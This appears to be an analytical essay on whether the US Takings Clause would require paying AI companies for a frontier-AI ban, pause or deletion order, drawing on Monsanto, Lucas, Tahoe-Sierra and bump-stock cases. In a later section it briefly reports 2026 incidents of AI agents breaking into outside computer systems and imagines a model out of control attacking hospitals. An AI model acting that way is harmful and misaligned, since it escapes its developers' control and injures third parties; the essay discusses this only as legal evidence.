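The U.S. Supreme Court decided most of *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) on the basis of Monsanto's expectations. The company had spent more than $23.6m on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to give the EPA to register its pesticides. In 1972 and again in 1978, Congress changed the rules on what the agency could do with such data, so the Court sorted the data by when Monsanto had submitted it.

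| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided | Could disclosing or using the data be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing on whether the agency could disclose the data or use them for other applicants | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A guarantee that the agency would not disclose trade secrets or use them for other applicants | Yes, if the agency broke the guarantee and Monsanto did not receive adequate payment |
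| From 1 October 1978 | Permission to disclose much of the data, and to use them for other applicants after ten years | No |

The Court called the expectations factor "so overwhelming" that it settled the claims over the earliest and latest data by itself.

AI developers are in roughly Monsanto's position before 1972. No federal law bans their work or guarantees that they can continue it. The Court thought that the law's silence gave Monsanto no protection, because the pesticide industry had long attracted public concern and significant regulation, and the government might well decide to disclose the data. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point, noting that the trial court had not found that the agency's practice of using one company's data for another was publicly known.

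Many people are concerned about AI, but it was lightly regulated when developers made their largest investments. Monsanto had also handed over its data in return for a registration. In *Horne* the Court refused to apply the same reasoning to raisin growers, because selling ordinary produce is not a special government benefit. A developer that needed no licence to train its model could make the same argument. Its position would be weaker if it trained a later model under a charter like those in S. 5493, with terms that let the government withdraw permission.

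### How much does an owner have to foresee?

Companies in heavily regulated fields have to expect more rules. In *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986), employers objected when Congress made companies pay to leave a shared pension scheme. The Supreme Court rejected their takings claim, partly because Congress had regulated pensions for years and an earlier law had already made some departing employers liable.

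But even notice of an existing rule doesn't always defeat a claim. Anthony Palazzolo wanted to build on coastal wetland in Rhode Island. The state had restricted such building since 1971, and the land passed to him from his company in 1978. Rhode Island's highest court held that he couldn't challenge rules older than his ownership. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), because it would let a state put "an expiration date on the Takings Clause". Justice O'Connor supplied the fifth vote on the understanding that notice would still count as one factor, while Justice Scalia thought it should not count at all. Palazzolo still lost in 2005, when a state judge ruled against him partly because his expectations had been unreasonable.

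In *Appolo Fuels v. United States* (2004), a case about coal mining, the Federal Circuit listed three questions for this factor:

- Did the owner work in a highly regulated industry?
- Did it know about the problem behind the regulation when it bought the property?
- Could it have anticipated such a regulation, given the regulatory environment at the time?

Developers have a good answer to the first question but a very weak one to the second, because a company that has warned of an AI catastrophe can't claim ignorance of the problem a ban is meant to solve. Most of the argument would be about the third question.

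An earlier Federal Circuit decision, *Good v. United States* (1999), is probably the government's best precedent. Lloyd Good bought 40 acres in the Florida Keys in 1973, under a contract that acknowledged problems in getting state and federal permission to dredge and fill. Two decades later, the government refused permission because his plans threatened two endangered animals. Good pointed out that the Endangered Species Act had not existed when he bought the land. The judges still rejected his claim, solely because he could not reasonably have expected to get permission. They reasoned that concern about the environment was already growing when he bought the land, and he must have known that the rules could tighten.

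### What developers have said

Some of the clearest warnings came before most of the investment. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. He announced xAI that July. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. Two weeks later Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

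Companies also promised to stop their own work in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls a "voluntary framework", dates from September 2023. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a certain level of ability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within set limits.

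On 1 June 2026 Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus for its share offering. Three days later its research institute recommended preserving "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic wanted a slowdown only if its global peers agreed and there was a way to enforce it.

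By September, Amodei thought that AI companies "must slow the pace" of improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Leaders of other large AI companies joined the call (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). In November, Amodei went further and proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of building better AI.

Both essays also contain passages that would help Anthropic in court. In September, Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic could therefore argue that it expected and even asked for regulation, but never expected a ban.

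The public version of the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. A passage quoted in Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026) is closer to the legal question. In it, Anthropic warns that the rules it supports could "affect how and when we develop or release new models".

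A prospectus is weak evidence that a company had notice of a particular law, because companies list every risk they can think of to avoid being sued by shareholders over a serious omission. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company nonetheless played down the danger.

The prospectus is good evidence of what Anthropic knew in October 2026, but not of what it expected when it signed its computing contracts. It had already committed itself to about $750bn of computing when it filed, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, or roughly $800bn by Mowshowitz's estimate.

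### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing the most advanced models (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

The groups use the executives' words as evidence that the companies know how dangerous their work is. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they cite Amodei and Musk on AI's potential to destroy civilisation, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to public health and enjoyment. They allege unlawful practices, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,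 Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the allegations.

Nobody in the case is asking for compensation, so the court will not decide whether a ban is a taking. But the government could reuse the quotations in a takings case to show what developers knew. The suit may also affect expectations from now on, because a company that orders chips after 12 November 2026 knows that a judge might forbid it to train frontier models with them.

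Claims Journal reports that Florida made a similar request in September, when it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

### Is a warning the same as notice?

The companies' most obvious reply is that a warning about a technology is not notice of a particular law. Somebody who fears an AI catastrophe might expect Congress to require testing or licences, which Altman asked for. *Good* weakens this reply, since Good lost because of a law passed after he bought his land. But in 1973 he already needed federal permission to fill wetland and knew it might be hard to get, whereas an American developer needed no permission to train a model in 2023 or 2025.

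The owners' better reply is that the regulatory environment gave little sign of a ban when they invested. OpenAI and Anthropic signed large compute contracts in October and November 2025, after President Trump had revoked the reporting order and about ten months before anyone introduced S. 5493. As late as November 2026, according to Claims Journal, his administration was declining to regulate AI on a large scale. Government encouragement of AI investment could strengthen the owners' case further. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, argued in Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming. But he said this in June, just after the order against Fable 5, when intervention was much easier to foresee.

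It would also be odd if an owner could lose compensation merely for having been pessimistic, because the Court held in *Monsanto* that a reasonable expectation must be more than a "unilateral expectation", which means that an owner's optimism isn't enough to win compensation.

The government could answer that an owner must also have relied on the law as it stood. In *Loveladies Harbor v. United States* (1994), the New Jersey wetland case, the Federal Circuit explained that this factor limits compensation to owners who bought their property relying on the absence of the challenged rule. A company that announced in 2023 that governments might have to stop AI, and then spent billions on it, seems to have accepted that risk. This argument is the most damaging use of the warnings. It is strongest against Musk, who had asked for a moratorium, and weaker against executives who asked for licences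 or safety tests.

Treating public warnings as a waiver could also discourage companies from giving them. If each warning reduced a company's compensation, its lawyers would tell executives to stop, just when governments depend on developers to report dangers. American evidence law has a rule for a similar problem, though no such rule protects warnings about AI. If a shop repairs a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because otherwise shops might hesitate to make repairs.

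The problem is smaller if courts ask what a reasonable company in the industry would have foreseen. The 2023 statements were front-page news, so a developer that kept quiet had much the same notice as one that signed them and would gain little from its silence. Securities law also limits how quiet a company can be when it sells shares to the public.

An industry-wide standard would be harder on lenders, landlords and chip owners, many of whom never issued any warnings. A landlord who built a data centre in 2021 for ordinary cloud computing had little reason to expect an AI ban. A lender who financed a site for a single frontier developer in 2026 had some notice from news coverage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can't easily claim to be bystanders, because they own huge numbers of AI chips and signed the Seoul commitments.

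According to *Of Windfalls and Property Rights*, an article about the *Palazzolo* debate, regulatory takings claims usually depend on the owner's expectations. Those expectations decided *Good* and most of *Monsanto*, but the judges in both cases relied heavily on what the government had already done. Owners who won could often point to a government promise. For example, the apartment owners who won in 2003 worked in a heavily regulated field, but federal rules and their mortgage documents had given them the right to pay off their loans early. No court seems to have rejected a takings claim just because the owner had publicly warned about its own product. AI companies' warnings would probably count against them as supporting evidence, but not defeat their claims alone.

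A court could also follow *Monsanto* and divide a claim by date. Suppose the example firm bought $5bn of its $20bn of chips after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. If the $12bn fall in the chips' value were spread evenly, $3bn of it would relate to the later purchases. The firm's claim to that part would be only slightly weaker, because the bill was unlikely to pass. The bill would matter much less to the claim for the other $9bn, but the size of the loss, at 60%, would still be a bigger obstacle than anything the firm's chief executive had said.

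## Can a government ban something dangerous without paying?

Besides citing the companies' own warnings, the government can use an older defence. It can argue that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers other people, so a government that ends the danger has taken nothing. US courts used to accept this argument fairly readily but have since narrowed it, and no court has applied it to AI.

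### Breweries, bricks and cedar trees

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877 for $10,000. Kansas voters banned making and selling alcoholic drinks in 1880, and the law enforcing the ban took effect the next May. Mugler kept brewing, and a court fined him. According to the agreed facts in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the building was worth no more than $2,500 for any other purpose, a loss of at least 75%.

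The Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed Mugler nothing. It held that a state does not appropriate property when it bans a use that valid legislation declares harmful to health, morals or safety. Mugler had built his brewery when brewing was legal, but Kansas had never promised to leave its laws unchanged. The Court also said in *Mugler* that judges must reject a supposed safety law that has "no real or substantial relation" to safety. The outcome had not been obvious, because a year earlier the federal judge David Brewer had decided in *State of Kansas v. Walruff* that a state could not prohibit a legal business without compensating its owner.

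The Los Angeles brickyard owner in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915) had bought his land when it was outside the city. The city grew around him and then banned brickmaking in the area because of the smoke and dust. He received no compensation, although he had been there before his neighbours.

*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is closer to an order to delete model weights. Virginia's red cedars carried a fungus that did them little harm but ruined apples, one of the state's main crops. A state official ordered owners to cut down infected cedars within two miles of an orchard. The owners had done nothing wrong, and the Supreme Court said it did not need to decide whether the trees were a nuisance. It held that a state forced to choose between two kinds of property could save the one it considered more valuable to the public. The cedar owners in the case got $100 towards the cost of felling and could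 keep the timber, whereas a company that deleted its weights would have nothing left to sell.

The Court applied similar reasoning to a federal ban in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919). Congress had banned the sale of whiskey for drinking, and distillers had large stocks in their warehouses. The Court found no taking, partly because the law had given them more than seven months to sell. A phase-out period for AI models could similarly help the government defend against takings claims.

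### How *Lucas* narrowed the rule

South Carolina relied on these cases when it stopped David Lucas from building on his beachfront plots. Its legislature had found that building there harmed the coast, and the state's highest court thought that finding was enough to let the state avoid paying him.

Justice Scalia disagreed, because almost any law can be described as preventing harm. If a plausible description were enough, he wrote, the test would be "whether the legislature has a stupid staff". So when a rule removes all economic use of land, the state must pay unless it can show that its property or nuisance law already forbade what the owner wanted to do. A nuisance is, roughly, an activity that unreasonably interferes with neighbours or the public. A judge would weigh how much harm the activity does, how valuable it is and how easily someone could avoid the harm.

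South Carolina failed that test. According to ELR's *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the state court found no basis in common law (the law made through judges' decisions) for stopping the houses, and ordered the trial court to work out Lucas's damages. The state later bought the plots and resold them for building, which weakened its claim that houses there were harmful.

*Lucas* did not overrule the older cases. Scalia noted that none of them involved a claim that land had lost all its value, so a government can still rely on them when its ban causes only a partial loss. The nuisance exception also applies beyond land-use rules. In *Cedar Point*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government owes nothing for making an owner stop a nuisance, because the owner never had a right to cause one. The government might therefore owe nothing even for ordering a company to hand over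 model weights, if keeping them was already unlawful.

### The bump-stock cases

A bump stock is an attachment that uses a rifle's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles fitted with bump stocks to kill 58 people. The next year the federal firearms agency, the ATF, issued a rule that classified the devices as machine guns. Owners had 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, and the government paid them nothing.

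In 2019 the Court of Federal Claims dismissed two lawsuits by bump stock owners, who wanted compensation after the federal firearms agency (ATF) classified the devices as illegal machine guns. It relied on the police power, a government's authority to restrict property to protect health, safety and the public. The Federal Circuit upheld both dismissals for a narrower reason, explained in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). Congress had banned possession of new machine guns in 1986, before anyone made bump stocks, and the owners accepted that the ATF was correct to interpret the ban as covering them. The court therefore held that the owners had never had a property right to keep the devices. The ATF had sent ten letters between 2008 and 2017 saying that various models were legal, but its handbook warned that it could correct such letters later.

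The judges deliberately left the police-power argument undecided. The Supreme Court has said that the "public use" for which a government may take property extends as far as the police power, so if the government owed nothing for police-power measures, it is hard to see when it would ever have to pay. Judge Evan Wallach would have accepted the argument anyway, at least for dangerous and unusual weapons.

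*McCutchen* gives the government little help with a first ban on frontier AI. No existing federal law forbids possessing a frontier model, and the judges stressed that the machine-gun ban specifically defined the weapon by how it works, unlike laws that only announce a broad goal. The decision would help the government much more after a ban. If a company trained a model after S. 5493 became law, and the new department later classified the model as superintelligence, the company would be in roughly the position of the bump-stock owners. A letter from the department clearing the model might not protect the company.

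In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that bump stocks are not machine guns and that the ATF's rule was unlawful. The ruling removed the basis for the Federal Circuit's decision, and the Court of Federal Claims reopened one of the lawsuits.

Slide Fire, formerly the only American maker of bump stocks, joined the case. It says it destroyed more than 85,000 of them, worth $350 to $1,200 each, which puts its claim for the devices at roughly $30m to $102m. Smith (2026), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, refused to dismiss the claim, rejecting the government's argument that ordering an owner to destroy something does not physically take it. The judge also let Slide Fire pursue its claim that the bump-stock rule had made its patents useless, and held that the total-wipeout rule can apply to intangible property.

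Both rulings would help a company ordered to delete its weights. But Smith decided only that the claims were plausible, and the Federal Circuit could disagree. He also wrote little about *Mugler* and the other harmful-use cases. In *Lane v. United States* (2025), a Texas case about three bump stocks, the court had already rejected the police-power argument, and the government dropped it in its second motion to dismiss. The *Lane* claim is also going ahead.

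In the opinion, Smith says that Congress exempted existing machine guns in 1986, letting people keep them, partly to avoid paying a large amount of compensation.

### State bans on possession

Appeals courts have ruled more favorably for the states. Maryland banned rapid-fire devices, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. The ban exempted existing owners who got permission from the ATF, but the ATF announced that it had no authority to process the applications, so the exemption protected nobody. Thacker (2020), in *Maryland Shall Issue, Incorporated v. Hogan*, still rejected the owners' claim, partly because few kinds of personal property are more heavily regulated than these devices. The opinion drew on an earlier case in which South Carolina had banned video poker machines without paying for them.

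Judge Julius Richardson's dissent is the best short statement of the owners' side. He argued that a law forcing people to get rid of their property or go to prison dispossesses them as surely as a seizure does. He also thought that a state must pay for this kind of taking even when it invokes its police power.

California banned possession of gun magazines holding more than ten rounds from July 2017. Owners could move them out of the state, sell them to a dealer or surrender them to the police. A trial judge found a taking that year, but an 11-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2021. The panel noted that owners could also alter their magazines to hold fewer rounds, and it found no authority for making a state pay whenever it adds an item to its list of contraband. The Ninth Circuit reaffirmed that ruling in *Duncan v. Bonta* (2025).

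The owners have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a state must compensate people when it makes them give up lawfully acquired property. SCOTUSblog listed the petition, *Duncan v. Bonta*, as pending after the justices had put off a decision ten times. A ruling for the owners would greatly strengthen AI companies' claims under a possession ban like the one Schlangen describes.

Without such a ruling, AI companies could still distinguish these cases because guns and gambling, unlike frontier models, have been tightly regulated for generations. The companies might also have fewer options than the magazine owners. Export controls could block a foreign sale, and it may be impossible to prove that a company has removed a model's dangerous capabilities.

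### Is a frontier model a nuisance?

If a court treated the loss of a model as total and applied the *Lucas* rule, the government could avoid paying only by showing that the law already forbade activities posing a serious risk of catastrophe, and that running or keeping the model was one of them.

Scalia gave the example of a nuclear power plant that turns out to sit on an earthquake fault. He wrote that the state could order the owner to remove it without paying compensation, even if the land had no other productive use. Nobody has been hurt in this example, and the plant was presumably legal when the company built it. The government's best argument is that frontier AI is similar, because researchers have now discovered that it is dangerous.

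A real case partly supports this. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine and dig up the waste. The state's environmental agency had issued permits for the site, and experts disagreed about whether the ground would sink or the chemicals explode. The court required a high probability of harm and found that the evidence showed one. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is very severe.

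That difference could decide an AI case. Suppose a judge accepted that a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, which under Ryan's approach might well make the model a nuisance. Under the majority's approach it would not, because the disaster would almost certainly not happen.

Disagreement among experts would also matter more to whether a company must be paid than to whether a legislature may pass the ban. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court let a state require smallpox vaccination although some doctors opposed it, because legislators may choose between competing theories. But under *Lucas*, a judge, not the legislature, has to decide whether existing law would have stopped the activity, and a judge who found the experts evenly split would probably rule for the company.

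The companies' best reply is that geologists can locate a fault and chemists can test waste, but nobody can reliably measure the chance of an AI catastrophe. Courts have stopped dangers before they materialised, but usually familiar ones, so precedent doesn't settle the question. The San Francisco lawsuit could change this, because a final judgment that frontier development is a public nuisance would give the government almost exactly what *Lucas* requires, at least in California.

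A government that has tolerated frontier AI may still be able to ban it without paying. Kansas had tolerated Mugler's brewery for several years and still owed him nothing. Scalia accepted that long use by many owners usually suggests an activity is lawful, but he added that new knowledge can change this. The government would have more trouble explaining why it was still using frontier models itself. If federal agencies kept theirs while private companies had to delete similar ones, a judge might doubt that the models were a nuisance.

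Exemptions would create the same difficulty. Scalia wrote that letting similar owners continue an activity counts against calling it a nuisance. A law that spared models finished before a cut-off date but ordered the deletion of an equally capable one finished a week later would be hard to defend as nuisance control. Exempting most existing models might save a legislature money but weaken its defence against claims by the owners of the rest.

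### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Such incidents give the government evidence of harm that doesn't depend on forecasts. Breaking into computers was already a crime, so no company can say it had a right to let its models do it.

But they support a narrower remedy more easily than a ban. If sparks from a factory chimney set fire to a neighbour's barn, a judge might first order the owner to fit a screen rather than close the factory. A developer would likewise offer to isolate its tests, restrict its agents' internet access or add monitoring, and the government would then need to show that these measures are inadequate. Repeated break-ins despite improved safeguards would be much better evidence of this than a single break-in.

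The incidents are also better evidence of some dangers than of others. They show that developers can lose control of what an agent does, which makes a larger loss of control more believable, but they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. I expect a judge would find that they help the government's case but aren't enough on their own to make every use of a frontier model a nuisance.

### Destroying property in an emergency

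Under the doctrine of public necessity, a government can sometimes destroy an innocent owner's property without paying if it must do so to avert an immediate disaster. The traditional example is pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading through a city. Scalia mentioned the doctrine in *Lucas* as another limit on owners' rights.

The leading modern case is *United States v. Caltex* (1952). As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals so that the enemy could not use them. It later paid for fuel and vehicles, but refused to pay for the terminals, and the Supreme Court agreed that it didn't have to.

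Courts disagree about how far the doctrine applies outside war. In *TrinCo v. United States* (2013), the Forest Service fought a wildfire by burning trees on private land, destroying timber the owner valued at about $6.6m. The Federal Circuit refused to dismiss the owner's claim. It held that the government had to prove a real emergency and an imminent danger that made burning those trees necessary.

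Police in McKinney, Texas, badly damaged Vicki Baker's house in 2020 while trying to catch an armed fugitive inside. A jury awarded her about $60,000, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the Constitution did not require payment because the damage had been necessary in an active emergency. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in 2024. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the Court had never decided whether such an exception exists and called the question important.

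The necessity defense would fit an order to wipe servers on which a model was running out of control and attacking hospitals, but it would fit a permanent ban poorly. If Congress debated a bill for six months and then gave companies another three to comply, the government would struggle to argue under *TrinCo* that the danger was immediate enough to excuse it from paying.

### Chips that are harmless in other uses

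The harmful-use cases support restricting the use of chips much more strongly than they support confiscating them. Kansas banned brewing for drink but left Mugler his building, which he could have used for something else. A frontier AI ban would similarly leave the example firm with chips it could use for other work. The firm would probably get no compensation for their fall in value, since even a 60% loss is smaller than Mugler's.

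Seizing the chips would be different. *Mugler* also allowed states to destroy property without paying, but the Court was describing property that someone had used illegally to maintain a nuisance. Chips that trained models only while training was legal don't fit that description. The government could argue that any large stock of chips is a threat because it might be used for secret training, much as Virginia's cedars threatened orchards miles away. But the cedars already carried the fungus, and chips running weather forecasts don't endanger anyone.

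If the government confiscated the example firm's chips, it would therefore probably owe at least their $8bn resale value. Requiring the firm to keep the chips in a monitored facility, as the MIRI draft proposes, would address much of the danger and leave the firm with a far weaker claim to compensation.

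## Would a temporary pause have to be paid for?

A government that pauses frontier AI instead of banning it could still face these claims, because the Takings Clause can require payment for temporary losses. The two leading Supreme Court decisions on this question are both about land.

### The campground and the lake

In February 1978, a flood destroyed the buildings at a Lutheran church's campground in the Angeles National Forest. Los Angeles County then adopted an interim ban on construction in the area. The church claimed it had lost all use of its land, but California's courts would not let it seek compensation for the time before a court had found the ban to be a taking.

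The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). Once a rule has taken all use of a property, the government must pay for the period in which the rule applied, even if it later repeals the rule. So if a court found in the second year of an AI pause that the pause was a taking, Congress could limit the bill by ending the pause, but the government would still have to pay for the time it had been in force.

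The Court had only assumed that the county's ban was a taking, and it left the county free to argue that the ban was a safety regulation. It did not address ordinary delays, such as waiting for a building permit. California's courts then found no taking, although the interim ban had lasted more than six years.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court considered when a temporary ban is a taking. Building around Lake Tahoe was washing nutrients into the water, which fed algae and made the lake less clear. Between August 1981 and April 1984, a regional agency stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land while it wrote a plan. About 400 owners of vacant lots, most of whom had bought them to build homes, argued that losing all use of their land for 32 months was automatically a taking.

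The Court rejected that argument six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that owners could not treat 32 months of their ownership as a separate property, because every delay would then count as a total loss. He reasoned that a temporary ban can't make land worthless, because the land "will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted".

Stevens also worried that an automatic rule would make governments pay for permit delays and for closing off crime scenes. Officials facing a growing bill might rush their plans or give up on moratoria, and landowners would then hurry to build before a plan took effect. He added that a moratorium also benefits the owners it restricts, since it stops their neighbours from building.

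A moratorium can still require compensation under the ruling. Stevens accepted that one lasting more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", but the trial court had found that the agency acted in good faith and that 32 months was not unreasonable. He wrote that courts should use the Penn Central test and treat the length of the ban as one factor. The Tahoe owners had disavowed that test, so the justices didn't apply it.

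Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He would not have required compensation for ordinary permit delays, but he considered the Tahoe ban to have lasted almost six years, because a court order had kept the owners from building from 1984 until the agency adopted a revised plan in 1987. He also pointed out that the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years. In his view, the Tahoe ban was much like a lease of the land, for which the government would have had to pay rent.

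A company seeking payment for an AI pause would first have to prove a taking, usually under the *Penn Central* test. *First English* would matter only if the company did so.

### Gold mines, gyms and tenants

The closest precedent for pausing a whole legal industry comes from the Second World War. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to stop new work within a week and close within 60 days. The Board wanted to save equipment and hoped the miners would move to copper mines. The order lasted almost 33 months, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court found no taking. Justice Harold Burton wrote that the government had never taken possession of the mines, and that temporary limits on business were insignificant compared with the lives lost in war.

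Justice John Marshall Harlan replied in dissent that this was the only wartime order to shut down a lawful and productive industry. He argued that the government had got everything it wanted from the mines, because it wanted them idle. An AI developer could say the same about a pause. The government would have to persuade a court that the danger from AI justified treating peacetime like wartime. It would also have to address the fact that the gold was still there after three years, whereas an AI developer's assets might lose value during a pause.

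During the Covid-19 pandemic, states and cities closed businesses they considered nonessential, and owners who sued for compensation mostly lost. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court relied on *Tahoe-Sierra* because the closures were temporary. A federal appeals court rejected a Mississippi tanning salon's claim in *Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus* (2022). But the city had closed the salon for only weeks, so the case is weak support for a two-year pause.

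Landlords have had more success against a temporary ban. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, barred landlords from evicting tenants for unpaid rent, though the tenants still owed the money. The ban lasted nearly a year, until the Supreme Court let a ruling against it take effect and said the landlords were "virtually certain" to prove that the agency had exceeded its powers.

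Some landlords then sought compensation. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case because the CDC lacked authority to issue the order, but the Federal Circuit revived the case in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). Judge Sharon Prost explained that officials acting in good faith within the general scope of their duties can make the government liable, even if their order turns out to be unlawful. She also held that the landlords had plausibly alleged a physical taking.

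Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, warning that the "specter of takings liability" would change how agencies weigh their actions (Law360, *Fed. Circ.'s Eviction Ban Ruling a Big Win for Landlords*). The Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case in June 2025 (Duane Morris, *Landlords Can Pursue Takings Claims Against U.S. Government for COVID-Era Eviction Moratorium*, 2025). The landlords still have to prove their claims. Later that month, the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a similar ban in Los Angeles, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissenting.

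A pause on training wouldn't force companies to let others occupy their property, so the physical-taking part of *Darby* wouldn't apply. It might apply if the government took over a company's chips or locked its weights in a federal vault during the pause, however briefly. The case's ruling on authority matters more widely, because the government could not defeat a claim just by admitting that an emergency order was illegal. For example, the order against Fable 5 rested on disputed powers, though 18 days of lost sales would make a weak claim under the Penn Central test.

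### What the data centre bill would stop

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, in March, but it has not become law. Under the bill, building or upgrading an AI data centre "may not commence or proceed" from the day of enactment, so a company with a half-finished site would have to stop work. The bill has no exemption for projects under way, not even for making an unfinished building weatherproof.

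The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or high-power server racks, whatever the owner uses them for. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, mentions only new projects, but the bill also bans upgrades to existing data centres. It doesn't define upgrading. An owner could keep an existing site running but might break the law by replacing old chips with better ones.

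The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that provide for federal approval of AI products, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share the industry's wealth and set conditions for future data centres, including local consent and union jobs. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. If Congress never passed these laws, the moratorium would be permanent in practice.

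The bill doesn't provide for compensation or let owners apply for hardship relief. A developer that had borrowed $2bn at 7% for a half-built site would pay $140m a year in interest until Congress acted. The land and building shell would keep some value, so *Tahoe-Sierra* would make an early claim difficult, but the claim would grow stronger each year. The developer might also struggle to sell the chips it had ordered, because the bill bans exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

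The pause in S. 5493 is also open-ended, because it would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready. Getting the department ready would be easier than passing a series of major laws, but it would still depend on funding from Congress and appointments by the president.

The Tahoe agency also missed its legal deadlines, but the trial court found that it had acted in good faith. Stevens wrote that without that finding, the justices might have concluded that the agency was stalling. If a president who disliked the new department left its senior posts empty, AI companies could credibly argue that the government was stalling.

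### Why AI is different from land

According to evidence at the trial, a typical Tahoe owner held a lot for 25 years before building on it, so the 32-month moratorium took up about 11% of that time. A two-year pause would last a third longer than the whole commercial life of the example firm's newest model, which is equivalent to a moratorium of about 33 years for the Tahoe owners.

The table assumes that the model is six months old when the pause begins, that the firm can't sell access to it during the pause, and that its remaining commercial life keeps running out. It also assumes that the chips are new and lose their value evenly over five years.

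| Length of pause | Training cost the firm can no longer recover | Value the chips lose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1.3bn of $2.7bn (50%) | $2bn of $20bn (10%) |
| 12 months | $2.7bn (100%) | $4bn (20%) |
| 24 months | $2.7bn (100%) | $8bn (40%) |
| 32 months | $2.7bn (100%) | $10.7bn (53%) |

The chips would lose that value without a pause too. The pause would cost the firm what the chips could have earned in the meantime, minus anything they earned from other work. The compute contract could cost more. If the firm owes its $30bn in equal instalments over five years, it would pay $12bn during a two-year pause for capacity it might not need. *Omnia* suggests the government wouldn't have to reimburse it.

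The firm would argue that *Tahoe-Sierra* depends on the assumption that property recovers its value after a moratorium, which is true of land but not of a model that has become obsolete. Stevens wrote in that case that courts must consider how long an owner's interest lasts as well as the size of the land. A tenant with 12 months left on a lease would lose all of that time to a two-year moratorium, and the firm could say that its model is more like the lease than the land.

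The government could reasonably reply that models become obsolete because companies release better ones. If a pause stopped every company from training new models, the example firm's model might still be among the best when it returned to the market. The firm would then still get its 12 months of sales, but two years late. This resembles Stevens's point about neighbours, since each company would benefit from the limits on the others.

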